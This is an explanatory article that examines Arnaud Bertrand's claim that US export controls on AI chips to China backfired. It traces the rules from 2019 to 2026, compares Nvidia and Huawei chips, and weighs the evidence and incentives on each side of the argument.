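# Arnaud Bertrand's argument that US chip export controls on China are backfiring

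## Who Arnaud Bertrand is and what the chip controls do

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of the chips that train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and of the machinery for making those chips. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence for it. The US government says these controls are meant to protect national security by keeping China behind in the technology. Arnaud Bertrand, a French entrepreneur and commentator, argues that the policy has backfired. He says it failed to slow Chinese AI, deprived American firms of their largest foreign market and pushed China to build its own chips.

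Bertrand made his name as the founder of HouseTrip, a holiday-rental site. When Skift (2012), a travel-industry publication, profiled him at 27, the site had just raised $40 million and was overtaking Airbnb in Europe. According to American Affairs' *Arnaud Bertrand*, an undated author page, TripAdvisor later bought the company, and he went on to found Me & Qi, a website about traditional Chinese medicine. The same page lists China as his home; he moved there around 2014. He now writes mostly about geopolitics, on X and in a Substack newsletter that has thousands of paying subscribers, according to Reletter's *Arnaud Bertrand*.

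Bertrand is openly sympathetic to China. In *West can learn from China about selection of elites and officials’ accountability*, an interview with Li (2022) for the state-run Global Times, he said that he would be a libertarian if he lived in the United States but was content with a very strong state in China. He also complained of a "relentless flow of anti-China propaganda" in European media. In *The most lied-about place on earth*, published in August 2026, Bertrand (2026) disputed Western accounts of Xinjiang. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's mass detentions there may amount to crimes against humanity. In Chinese state media, Beijing Review published a version of the essay under his name, *Misunderstandings lead to missing out* (2026), and People's Daily Online relayed it approvingly to French readers in *Pour Arnaud Bertrand, commentateur français, le Xinjiang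 est l'endroit sur lequel on* (2026).

All this is a reason to check his facts about China against other sources, but it does not settle whether he is right about chips. People with quite different loyalties make the same case. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes to Jensen Huang the view that tighter controls would only speed China towards self-reliance. Huang, who ran the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, had a large commercial interest in saying so. Bertrand himself, in *There is no AI race* (2026), accused most people who discuss AI of starting from a conclusion and "working backwards to find facts that fit".

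### Why AI depends on a handful of companies

A computer stores an AI model as a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, it multiplies the input by those numbers and adds up the results, many billions of times. An AI chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Engineers measure an AI chip's speed in teraflops (TFLOPS), or trillions of arithmetic operations a second. "Compute" is the total calculating capacity that a company or country has for this work.

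Training builds a model by running data through it, comparing its predictions with the right answers, adjusting its parameters slightly and repeating the process. The job is far too big for one chip, so engineers spread it over many, which have to exchange results constantly. Training therefore needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Inference, the running of a finished model, depends more on fast memory. A language model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the parameters from memory again, so its arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* reports that the Nvidia H200's larger, faster memory gives it materially better output than its predecessor on such work.

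The largest AI models each need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, and companies need still more to serve customers and try out new methods. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on research. The compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Carnegie's analysts conclude that the number of chips China can amass matters far more than which type of chip it can buy, though most of the American rules set limits on the individual chip.

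Very few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia designs the leading chips in the United States but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), to make them. TSMC depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's research note, credits the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together with "enormous advantages" in chip software, design, equipment and high-end manufacturing. A government that can command or persuade these few firms can cut off a whole country. The United States also claims legal authority over goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, and practically every advanced chip factory uses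 some.

### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The US Commerce Department took the first big step in May 2019, when it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell American goods without a licence. This had little to do with AI; the department cited national security, particularly charges that Huawei had broken US sanctions on Iran. A year later it extended the ban to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American technology, which cut the company off from TSMC. Huawei now designs the Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's.

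On 7 October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions from one company to all of China. The new rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chip-making equipment (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The official justification was that such chips help the military design weapons and make battlefield decisions faster. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim the month before. He said the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and had to keep as large a lead as possible.

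To define "advanced" chips, regulators use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication cancels out most of that advantage. The 2022 rule set a TPP limit of 4,800, which Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, converts to 300 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. The rule also set a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the speed of the links between chips, and it restricted only chips that reached both limits.

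Nvidia needed to stay below only one of the limits. Its best chip then, the H100, had more than three times the arithmetic speed the limit allowed. In March 2023 Nvidia released the H800 for China, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had a slower link, so the company could sell it there legally. The H800 and the earlier A800 were the first chips Nvidia weakened specifically for China to meet the American limits.

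The bureau closed that route in October 2023 to stop evasion of the 2022 rule. It dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP together with "performance density", roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that sellers could not get round the rule by bundling many small chips. It also applied the licence requirement to firms headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law bulletin, records that the bureau added 13 Chinese chip developers to the Entity List at the same time, which obliged foundries to get a licence before making chips for them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which reaches 148 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, just under one of the new thresholds of 150. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

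In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued two more rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The other rule, which dealt with foundries, stayed in effect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that Chinese firms had been obtaining restricted chips through third parties. In response, the bureau told foundries to presume that a chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or finer was restricted unless they had reliable assurances otherwise.

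President Trump has changed his policy on Nvidia's own sales repeatedly. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20 as well, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. It changed its mind in July, and in August it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. The new reasoning was close to the opposite of Sullivan's. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted China to buy enough American chips for its developers to get hooked on them. But Beijing banned its firms from buying Nvidia products in September, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank.

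On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, which the company had never weakened for export, and that the government would take 25%. The law firm Pillsbury dates the rule that put this into effect to 15 January 2026. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as an import duty when the chips from Taiwan pass through the United States for testing.

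The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the "presumption of denial", under which an application for a chip like this nearly always failed, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau now judges each of those applications on its merits. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The seller must show that the sale will not delay any American order, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen whoever uses them remotely. The stated aim is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is a much looser goal than keeping the largest possible lead, and whether the controls have worked depends a good deal on which goal one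 judges them by.

Under the January rule, a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai had some chance of approval, but its application for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies did need licences. This followed questions about whether such subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without them. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023.

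A Chinese developer could still train a model on restricted chips, without owning them or bringing them into China, by renting time in someone else's data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the public can still comment. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to ensure that nobody can circumvent the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It also states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

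The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by industry standards, and linked sites count as one. Operators already above that threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue the service. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exemption for American companies there. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption that a chip is restricted when its designer lacks American approval, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce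 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also reported the focus on third-party data centres.

Four days later the department added seven Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The H200 policy was still in place in early December. Rhodium Group treats ending those licences as a step Washington could still take.

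### Nvidia's chips on one scale

All four chips belong to Nvidia's 2022 Hopper generation, since succeeded by Blackwell. The processing speeds below are for 16-bit numbers, and TPP is that speed times 16. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

| Chip | Speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 | Barred from October 2022; within the limits for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
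| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 | Legal at its launch in March 2023; barred by the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences available again since August 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 | Barred until the January 2026 rule; case-by-case review since |

The H200 is thus 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Some sources, such as TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), give larger figures. TechInsights has 13 times, based on 3,958 TFLOPS for the H200 and 296 for the H20. Both are speeds on 8-bit numbers, but only the H200 figure assumes a shortcut that skips half of the calculations. Without the shortcut, the H200 reaches 1,979 TFLOPS, which is also 6.7 times the H20's speed.

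The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, so Nvidia's cuts to its arithmetic speed hurt it badly for training but much less for inference. Nvidia made no such cuts to the H200, which the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calls "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100". Since January 2026, Chinese buyers have been able to apply for the H200, which has all the arithmetic speed that the 2022 rule was meant to deny them and faster memory than the H100.

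## Bertrand's argument, step by step

By January 2026, when the US government made H200 sales to China possible, Bertrand had been arguing for more than a year that the controls did not work. He made this argument in three texts, and it changed over time.

On 27 December 2024, Bertrand posted on X about V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released the day before. He called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and an answer to the American restrictions. He was impressed by how little it cost to train, about $5.5 million. That figure covers only the final training run, which DeepSeek did on H800s, Nvidia's weakened chips for China. At this stage Bertrand was claiming that Chinese engineers could do a great deal with second-best chips, but not yet that they could do without Nvidia.

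On 18 October 2025, Bertrand cited Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero as a sign that the United States may have lost the AI race. But the figure measures sales, and by then Washington had required licences for the H20 and Beijing had banned its firms from buying Nvidia products. A total American ban would also reduce Nvidia's share to zero if everyone obeyed it, so a supporter of the controls could read the same figure as evidence of compliance.

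In *There is no AI race*, published on 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released V4, Bertrand declared that the controls had "already factually failed". V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. He wrote that it competed with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on most benchmarks at a small fraction of the price. He also wrote that it did not depend on CUDA, the software layer that programs use to run on Nvidia chips, and ran entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips through Huawei's own layer, CANN. He concluded that China had "its own domestic AI stack, top to bottom". However, running a finished model on Huawei chips is easier than training one on them, and Bertrand moves from one to the other without noting the difference.

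All three texts came before the November 2026 rule on remote access, so Bertrand was judging controls with a large gap in them. He may be right that tighter controls would also fail, but V4 cannot confirm that prediction.

### The premises and the charges

Put together, the texts yield an argument with five premises:

1. China reached the frontier anyway. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all have models at or near the level of the best American ones.
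2. The United States lost a market, since Nvidia went from 95% of Chinese sales to none.
3. The controls helped to create a rival set of chips and software, which now competes with the American one.
4. The value of a general-purpose technology comes from spreading it, as happened with electricity.
5. No country will gain lasting dominance through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual work of every kind.

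The word "backfire" loosely covers three separate charges that Bertrand makes: that the controls did not slow China, that they hurt the United States, and that they left China stronger than it would have been without them. China's arrival at the frontier is evidence for the first charge. Nvidia's lost market is evidence for the second, as is the comparison with electricity, which makes the harm far larger than one company's lost sales. Only the rival chips and software bear on the third. The premise about AGI proves none of the charges, but is meant to remove the main reason an American might have for accepting the harm.

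A policy backfires only if it is counterproductive, not if it is merely ineffective or expensive. To show that the controls backfired, Bertrand has to compare China as it is with China as it would have been without them. Comparing 2022 with 2026 isn't enough, because Chinese chips and models would have improved over those years anyway. He writes that American policies have "empirically helped create" the Chinese alternative. That alternative exists, but he doesn't estimate what Huawei would have built or sold if Chinese firms had been free to keep buying from Nvidia.

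Bertrand's argument also depends on which alternative he has in mind. Another Rhodium Group note contrasts "freeze-in-place" controls with a "sliding scale", under which American firms would keep selling China available technology in the hope of deepening its dependence. In 2022 Sullivan abandoned something like the sliding scale to seek the largest possible lead. The present controls could look worse than a sliding scale but better than free trade, or the reverse.

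Bertrand's claim that the controls are ineffective is also in tension with his claim that they are counterproductive. Chinese firms turned to Huawei because they could not count on getting Nvidia's chips. If the shortage was bad enough to redirect a whole industry, it probably slowed some firms down. Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, avoids this problem in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He grants that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept less capable technology, but objects that "delays are not the same as strategic success". In his view, uncertainty about American supply persuaded Chinese firms to invest in hardware they could control, while Huawei grew, shielded from foreign competitors. His argument that the controls hurt Chinese firms in the short run but strengthen them in the long run is easier to defend than Bertrand's,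 which does not allow for the short-run harm.

### The comparison with electricity

Bertrand asks readers to imagine that in 1890 the United States had declared electricity a matter of national security, put export controls on Edison's dynamos and Tesla's motors, and spent the next century making sure that only it and its political allies had the light bulb. He says everyone would have been poorer, Americans most of all, because companies like General Electric, Whirlpool and RCA made their fortunes by selling products that electricity made possible to a world that was electrifying.

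Bertrand applies this to AI using Huang's description of the industry as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He expects the lower four to become utilities with thin margins, and the lasting fortunes to go to companies that build products on top of them, as Apple did on mobile networks and Google on the internet. He therefore argues that a policy of slowing the technology's spread "gets the economics exactly backwards", because it steers American capital into layers that will be worth little and shrinks the market for applications.

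General Electric is an awkward example because, besides appliances, it built generators and turbines, which correspond to the chips in Huang's cake. The chip rules also do not forbid American companies from selling AI applications in China. Beijing has done more to close that market. It blocked Facebook and Google's search engine long before 2022.

A worse problem is that Bertrand's claims conflict. If chips are about to become a low-margin commodity, then Nvidia's loss of its Chinese customers, which he treated in October 2025 as a sign of national defeat, matters little. He also complains that the free Chinese alternative speeds up the commoditisation of models and chips, but by his own account that was going to happen anyway, and it helps whoever builds on them, Americans included.

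Castro makes a narrower argument that these objections don't refute. A platform gains from having many users and developers, so Nvidia's loses a little whenever a programmer learns Huawei's tools instead. This argument doesn't depend on a law about general-purpose technologies, but it does require some reason to think that Chinese programmers would otherwise have stayed with Nvidia.

### No race, and a lost one

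*There is no AI race* ends by saying that the United States has lost the race "on the hawks' own terms". The hawks are those who want the United States to reach AGI first and keep the advantage. Bertrand means that anyone who insists there is a race should also accept that it is over. He can say this without believing in the race himself, so the ending contradicts the title less than it seems to. He was less careful in October 2025, when he used the language of a race himself, including the phrase "Sputnik moment", which refers to the space race.

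But the hawks define the race as one to reach AGI, and if, as Bertrand insists, nobody is close to it, then even on their terms nobody has "lost" yet. His evidence, that Chinese models had drawn level in April 2026, would show only that the controls had failed to preserve a lead, though that is a serious charge in itself.

Bertrand fairly summarizes the hawks' reasoning that an AI system capable of research would design better chips and write its own successors, so the first country to have it would pull ahead faster than others could copy it. He replies that the models of the time could not reliably do what a competent six-year-old can, or multiply two four-digit numbers, though that description is now outdated. He adds that AI companies have an incentive to say AGI is near because their valuations depend on it. He also calls the question moot because, he says, the Chinese had caught up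 anyway.

By December 2026 Rhodium Group was placing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, "at the heart" of the debate over the controls. If that prospect is real, the question still matters. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with more compute could run more of the experiments that produce the next ones. The comparison with electricity would also be weaker, because electricity doesn't improve itself in this way. Much of Bertrand's economic argument therefore depends on his being right about AGI.

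Bertrand also objects on moral grounds. He thinks it would be wrong for any country to hold permanent dominance over all the others, and he asks readers outside the United States to imagine the current US administration having ten times as much leverage over them. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei has argued that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while offering a share of the benefits to countries that support their strategy. Bertrand calls this offer blackmail. He also complains that talk of winning crowds out the work of agreeing on what AI should and should not do.

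Anyone who shares this objection should oppose the controls more strongly the better they work. Bertrand therefore has little reason to regret the backfire he describes, since a free model that anyone can run on non-American chips is close to what he wants. He says that cheering for "team China" would be the same mistake in reverse, although he also credits China with "an infinitely better posture towards AI". His warning that the policy harms the United States could still be sound, even though he rejects the goal of the people he is advising. The objection also doesn't apply to everyone who favours the controls, because a person can want to keep certain chips from the Chinese military without wanting America to rule the world.

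### Huang as a witness

Bertrand relies heavily on Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, whose market figures he cites. Huang and Nvidia had made all three of Bertrand's charges months before the October 2025 post. Semafor reported in May 2025 that Huang had called the export control "a failure" and said it gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress* reports that Nvidia shared an opinion piece on X that August by Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host. Nvidia commented that the H20 controls "didn't slow China" and had only stifled American leadership.

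*Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Nvidia stopped counting on any Chinese revenue in June 2025 because the restrictions had become so tight. The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI* adds that Nvidia had reported billions in losses on unsold H20s and lobbied for months to get the ban lifted, and that Huang met Trump shortly before the reversal.

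Huang's account of Nvidia's sales is the more reliable part of his testimony. The head of a listed company has legal reasons to be careful about what he says on sales, and the slump he described continued after Washington relented. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold none of the chips to China, more than two months after Trump had agreed to allow the sales. Huang's opinion that the controls strengthened Huawei is less reliable, because Nvidia stood to earn billions if Washington believed it. Bertrand dismisses AI companies' claims about AGI because the companies have a financial interest in them, but he does not apply the same test to Huang.

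The two men also want different things. Nvidia argued in a post on X that American technology must remain the global standard for the United States to win the AI race. Bertrand thinks there should be no race. Nvidia gave no reason when Huang resigned, and his departure is not evidence for or against what he said about China.

Supporters of the controls have replied to Huang, or to the argument in general, rather than to Bertrand. One of them, Chris McGuire, worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he disputes Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking and sees signs that the controls are working. McGuire has a record in government to defend, just as Huang had a product to sell. But if he is right that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia, the rival that the controls supposedly created is much weaker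 than Bertrand thinks.

### Whether China's military would use Nvidia's chips

The US government justified the 2022 rule on military grounds. Bertrand responds with another of Huang's claims, that no military would build on foreign chips. This makes some sense, because a foreign government can cut off the supply without warning, as Washington did with the H20 in April 2025. If the claim is true, the controls cost American companies their sales without depriving the Chinese armed forces of anything they would have used.

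Twenty former national security officials and experts took the opposite view after the Trump administration let H20 sales resume. In an open letter to the Commerce Department, which The Decoder quotes, they called the chip "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". They noted that it outperformed the H100 at inference, and warned that it would enable autonomous weapons, surveillance platforms and faster battlefield decisions. Nvidia called the criticism "misguided" and said the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities. The quoted passages are forecasts of what the Chinese military could do with the chips, while Huang's point was that it would not choose to use them that way.

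Castro offers better evidence on that point, mentioning a report on hundreds of cases in which Chinese military entities sought advanced Nvidia chips despite the controls. We can't tell from "sought" how many they obtained or what they wanted them for. Still, a military that refused on principle to build on foreign chips would not have sought them hundreds of times, so Huang's claim is too strong. A weaker version may be true, in which Chinese commanders insist on domestic chips for weapons that have to keep working in a war but still want Nvidia's for research at home. That would not help Bertrand much, because the 2022 rule was written partly to hinder weapons design.

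Castro knows about these cases but still thinks the policy is backfiring. He says its purpose was always to preserve America's lead in AI and semiconductors, not just to make individual chips harder for China to get. That is much closer to what Sullivan said in 2022 than to the military justification in the rule.

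## Whether the controls created China's chip industry and closed Nvidia's market

Before 2022, a Chinese company that bought Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's got slower chips, and its engineers had to adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA to run on Huawei's CANN. Few companies saw a reason to do this, so Huawei earned little from AI chips and had few demanding customers to show it what was wrong with the chips.

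An American ban takes the better product off the market for every buyer at once, leaving domestic makers with customers who cannot go elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts a protected home market among China's structural advantages, because steady demand lets firms cut costs and pay for research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, says that Chinese developers also expose more faults as they run more work on Ascend chips, and Huawei can use what it learns to improve its CANN software and design its next chip. Nvidia built much of CUDA's advantage this way with American AI companies. Epoch thinks this process has barely begun in China, because CANN remains years behind and Chinese developers "still reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it".

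Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has thanked the United States for the pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, which relays an account by Huawei Central, an interviewer asked him in 2026 how the company had come up with LogicFolding, which stacks a chip's circuits in layers. Xu replied that "we wouldn't have done something like this" if the United States had not forced Huawei and the whole country. Like Huang, he has an interest in persuading Washington that its controls are futile. LogicFolding also works around China's inability to print circuits as fine as TSMC's, and Epoch does not expect an Ascend chip that uses it until 2030.

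### What changed after 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that Beijing has put $150 billion of public money into the effort since 2014. Beijing wanted Chinese suppliers to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by 2025, but they met only about 30%. Chinese chipmakers were also reluctant to buy Chinese machinery, which had 10% to 15% of the home market before the controls. Its share then rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%.

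This is the best evidence that the controls were counterproductive. Beijing paid subsidies both before and after 2022, so subsidies alone do not easily explain the acceleration. CSIS argues that willing customers had been missing until the fear of losing foreign supplies provided them. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on another study with a similar conclusion.

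Still, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the controls. Factories and research programmes take years to pay off, so some of the later gains may come from the earlier spending. Beijing also began to give firmer orders, and in 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS itself says there are no comprehensive data on the pace of the shift, and it thinks the machinery gains are probably mostly in the production of older kinds of chip, which were not the main target of the American rules.

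ITIF's *Backfire*, an October 2025 study by Rodrigo Balbontin, examines the sanctions on Huawei that began in 2019, not the AI chip rules. Huawei had been working on its own operating system, HarmonyOS, for years as a precaution, and released it three months after the sanctions began. ITIF argues that the later loss of Google's and Microsoft's software sped up its spread, and HarmonyOS now runs on more than a billion devices. Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment rose from 29% in early 2018 to 31% in 2024.

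The sanctions plainly hurt Huawei's chip business. Its share of the world market for smartphone processors fell from 16% in 2020 to zero in 2022, and had recovered to only 4% by early 2025. The company's revenue had not fully recovered either. ITIF is right that the sanctions failed to cripple Huawei, but these figures don't support its subtitle's claim that they "helped" the company.

ITIF's explanation of how Huawei survived also weakens the case that the controls made it strong. Huawei began preparing in 2012, when a congressional committee called it a security risk. It more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020, and by 2019 it had received a total of $75 billion in state support. Its research spending grew more slowly after the sanctions, although it took up a larger share of revenue. The 2012 warning was arguably American pressure too, but a warning costs American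 exporters nothing, and if it was enough to make Huawei start preparing, the later bans explain less of what the company achieved.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, Huawei's 2026 output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of American output. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but reads its memory about as fast.

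Huawei looks stronger in market share. The research firm TrendForce, which CSIS cites, projected that Chinese suppliers together would take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Huawei is the largest, but CSIS counts at least nine that have passed 10,000 chips in shipments or orders, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of a chip that it compares to the H20. If Nvidia is selling almost nothing in China, the Chinese share of legal sales is probably above 50%. But a ban raises the domestic share even if Chinese chips don't improve, so output and performance are better measures of whether it strengthened the industry.

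Many of the Ascend chips sold so far also used dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip of 2025, uses two dies. Three million would be enough for 1.5 million such chips, nearly double Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total production that year.

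The 910C's memory was foreign too. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the die. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates Huawei's production for that year as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
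|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory in place of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips therefore still depend on foreign memory, and half use a slower substitute. Huawei also now relies much more for its dies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which American and allied controls prevent from getting the best chip-making machines. Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 is slower than the 910C, according to its specifications.

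These limits are loosening. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that SMIC plans to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026 and is trying out a 5-nanometre process. CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding its HBM production many times over. AI Central also says the Ascend 950PR is the chip that supports inference for DeepSeek's V4. The 950PR comes much closer than the 910C to Bertrand's description of a domestic stack "top to bottom". But SMIC still prints its most advanced chips with Dutch machines, which are an older type than the ones the Netherlands withholds.

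The American rules also work against each other. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while the restrictions on foundries, machinery and memory make it harder for Huawei to serve them. Huawei released its CANN software in 2018 and its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, in 2019. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's newest production lines and Korean memory, and its chips would probably be better. SMIC would have had fewer orders but better machines, so the controls' net effect on it is hard to judge. Chinese makers of chip-making machinery are the most likely to have benefited overall, so the argument that the controls backfired is much stronger for them than for the Ascend, the example Bertrand relies on.

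This suggests a different policy, in which the United States would sell China finished chips but still withhold the means of making them. Huawei would then face both a strong competitor and a shortage of good tools.

### What happened when Washington reopened sales

Since the summer of 2025, the Trump administration has eased restrictions on selling Nvidia chips to China, first for the H20 and then for the H200. If American restrictions had been the only thing keeping Chinese buyers from Nvidia, sales should have recovered.

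Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 so strongly that Nvidia halted production in August 2025, according to ITIF, and the ban followed a month later. When the H200 became available, the government reportedly told companies not to buy American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and planned to cap imports, CSIS says. Tom's Hardware adds that customs officers were told to stop H200s at the border. The two governments' conditions also conflicted. According to AI Central, Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad.

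Chinese companies themselves wanted Nvidia's chips. The Institute for Progress cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, more than Huawei's expected output of Ascends for the whole year.

Critics of the controls say that Washington had already destroyed the trust on which such sales depend. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* says that the new licensing policy "did not restore predictability" and that the controls had made a domestic alternative the rational choice. A government might understandably agree after Washington barred the H20 and allowed it again within four months, but two million orders suggest that many companies were willing to take the risk. Castro's account, that uncertainty about supply persuaded the firms themselves to switch, is therefore incomplete without Beijing's directives.

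Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway, and the goals it set in 2014 and 2015 support this claim. In December 2025, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington has since offered a chip more than six times as fast as the H20, and Beijing still obstructed it, which is evidence against his view. He could answer that Beijing was holding out for Blackwell, which Washington has not offered.

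Neither side's account is complete. Beijing had wanted self-reliance for years before 2022, yet it let its companies buy nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia. It began to make them stop buying from Nvidia only after the United States had shown it would cut off supply and Huawei had a usable substitute. China gave up little by rejecting the H20. In tests by DeepSeek's researchers, Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, whereas the H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Washington's limits on the chips Nvidia could sell had lowered the standard Huawei had to meet.

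Beijing's refusal of the H200 is harder to explain this way, because Huawei had no chip as good and could not make enough of the chips it had. Beijing accepted a shortage for the sake of independence. It may have learned to do so from the controls, or it may always have meant to do so once it could. The refusal cannot show which, because it came after the controls began, and nobody knows what Beijing would have done if Nvidia's chips had stayed freely on sale in 2022.

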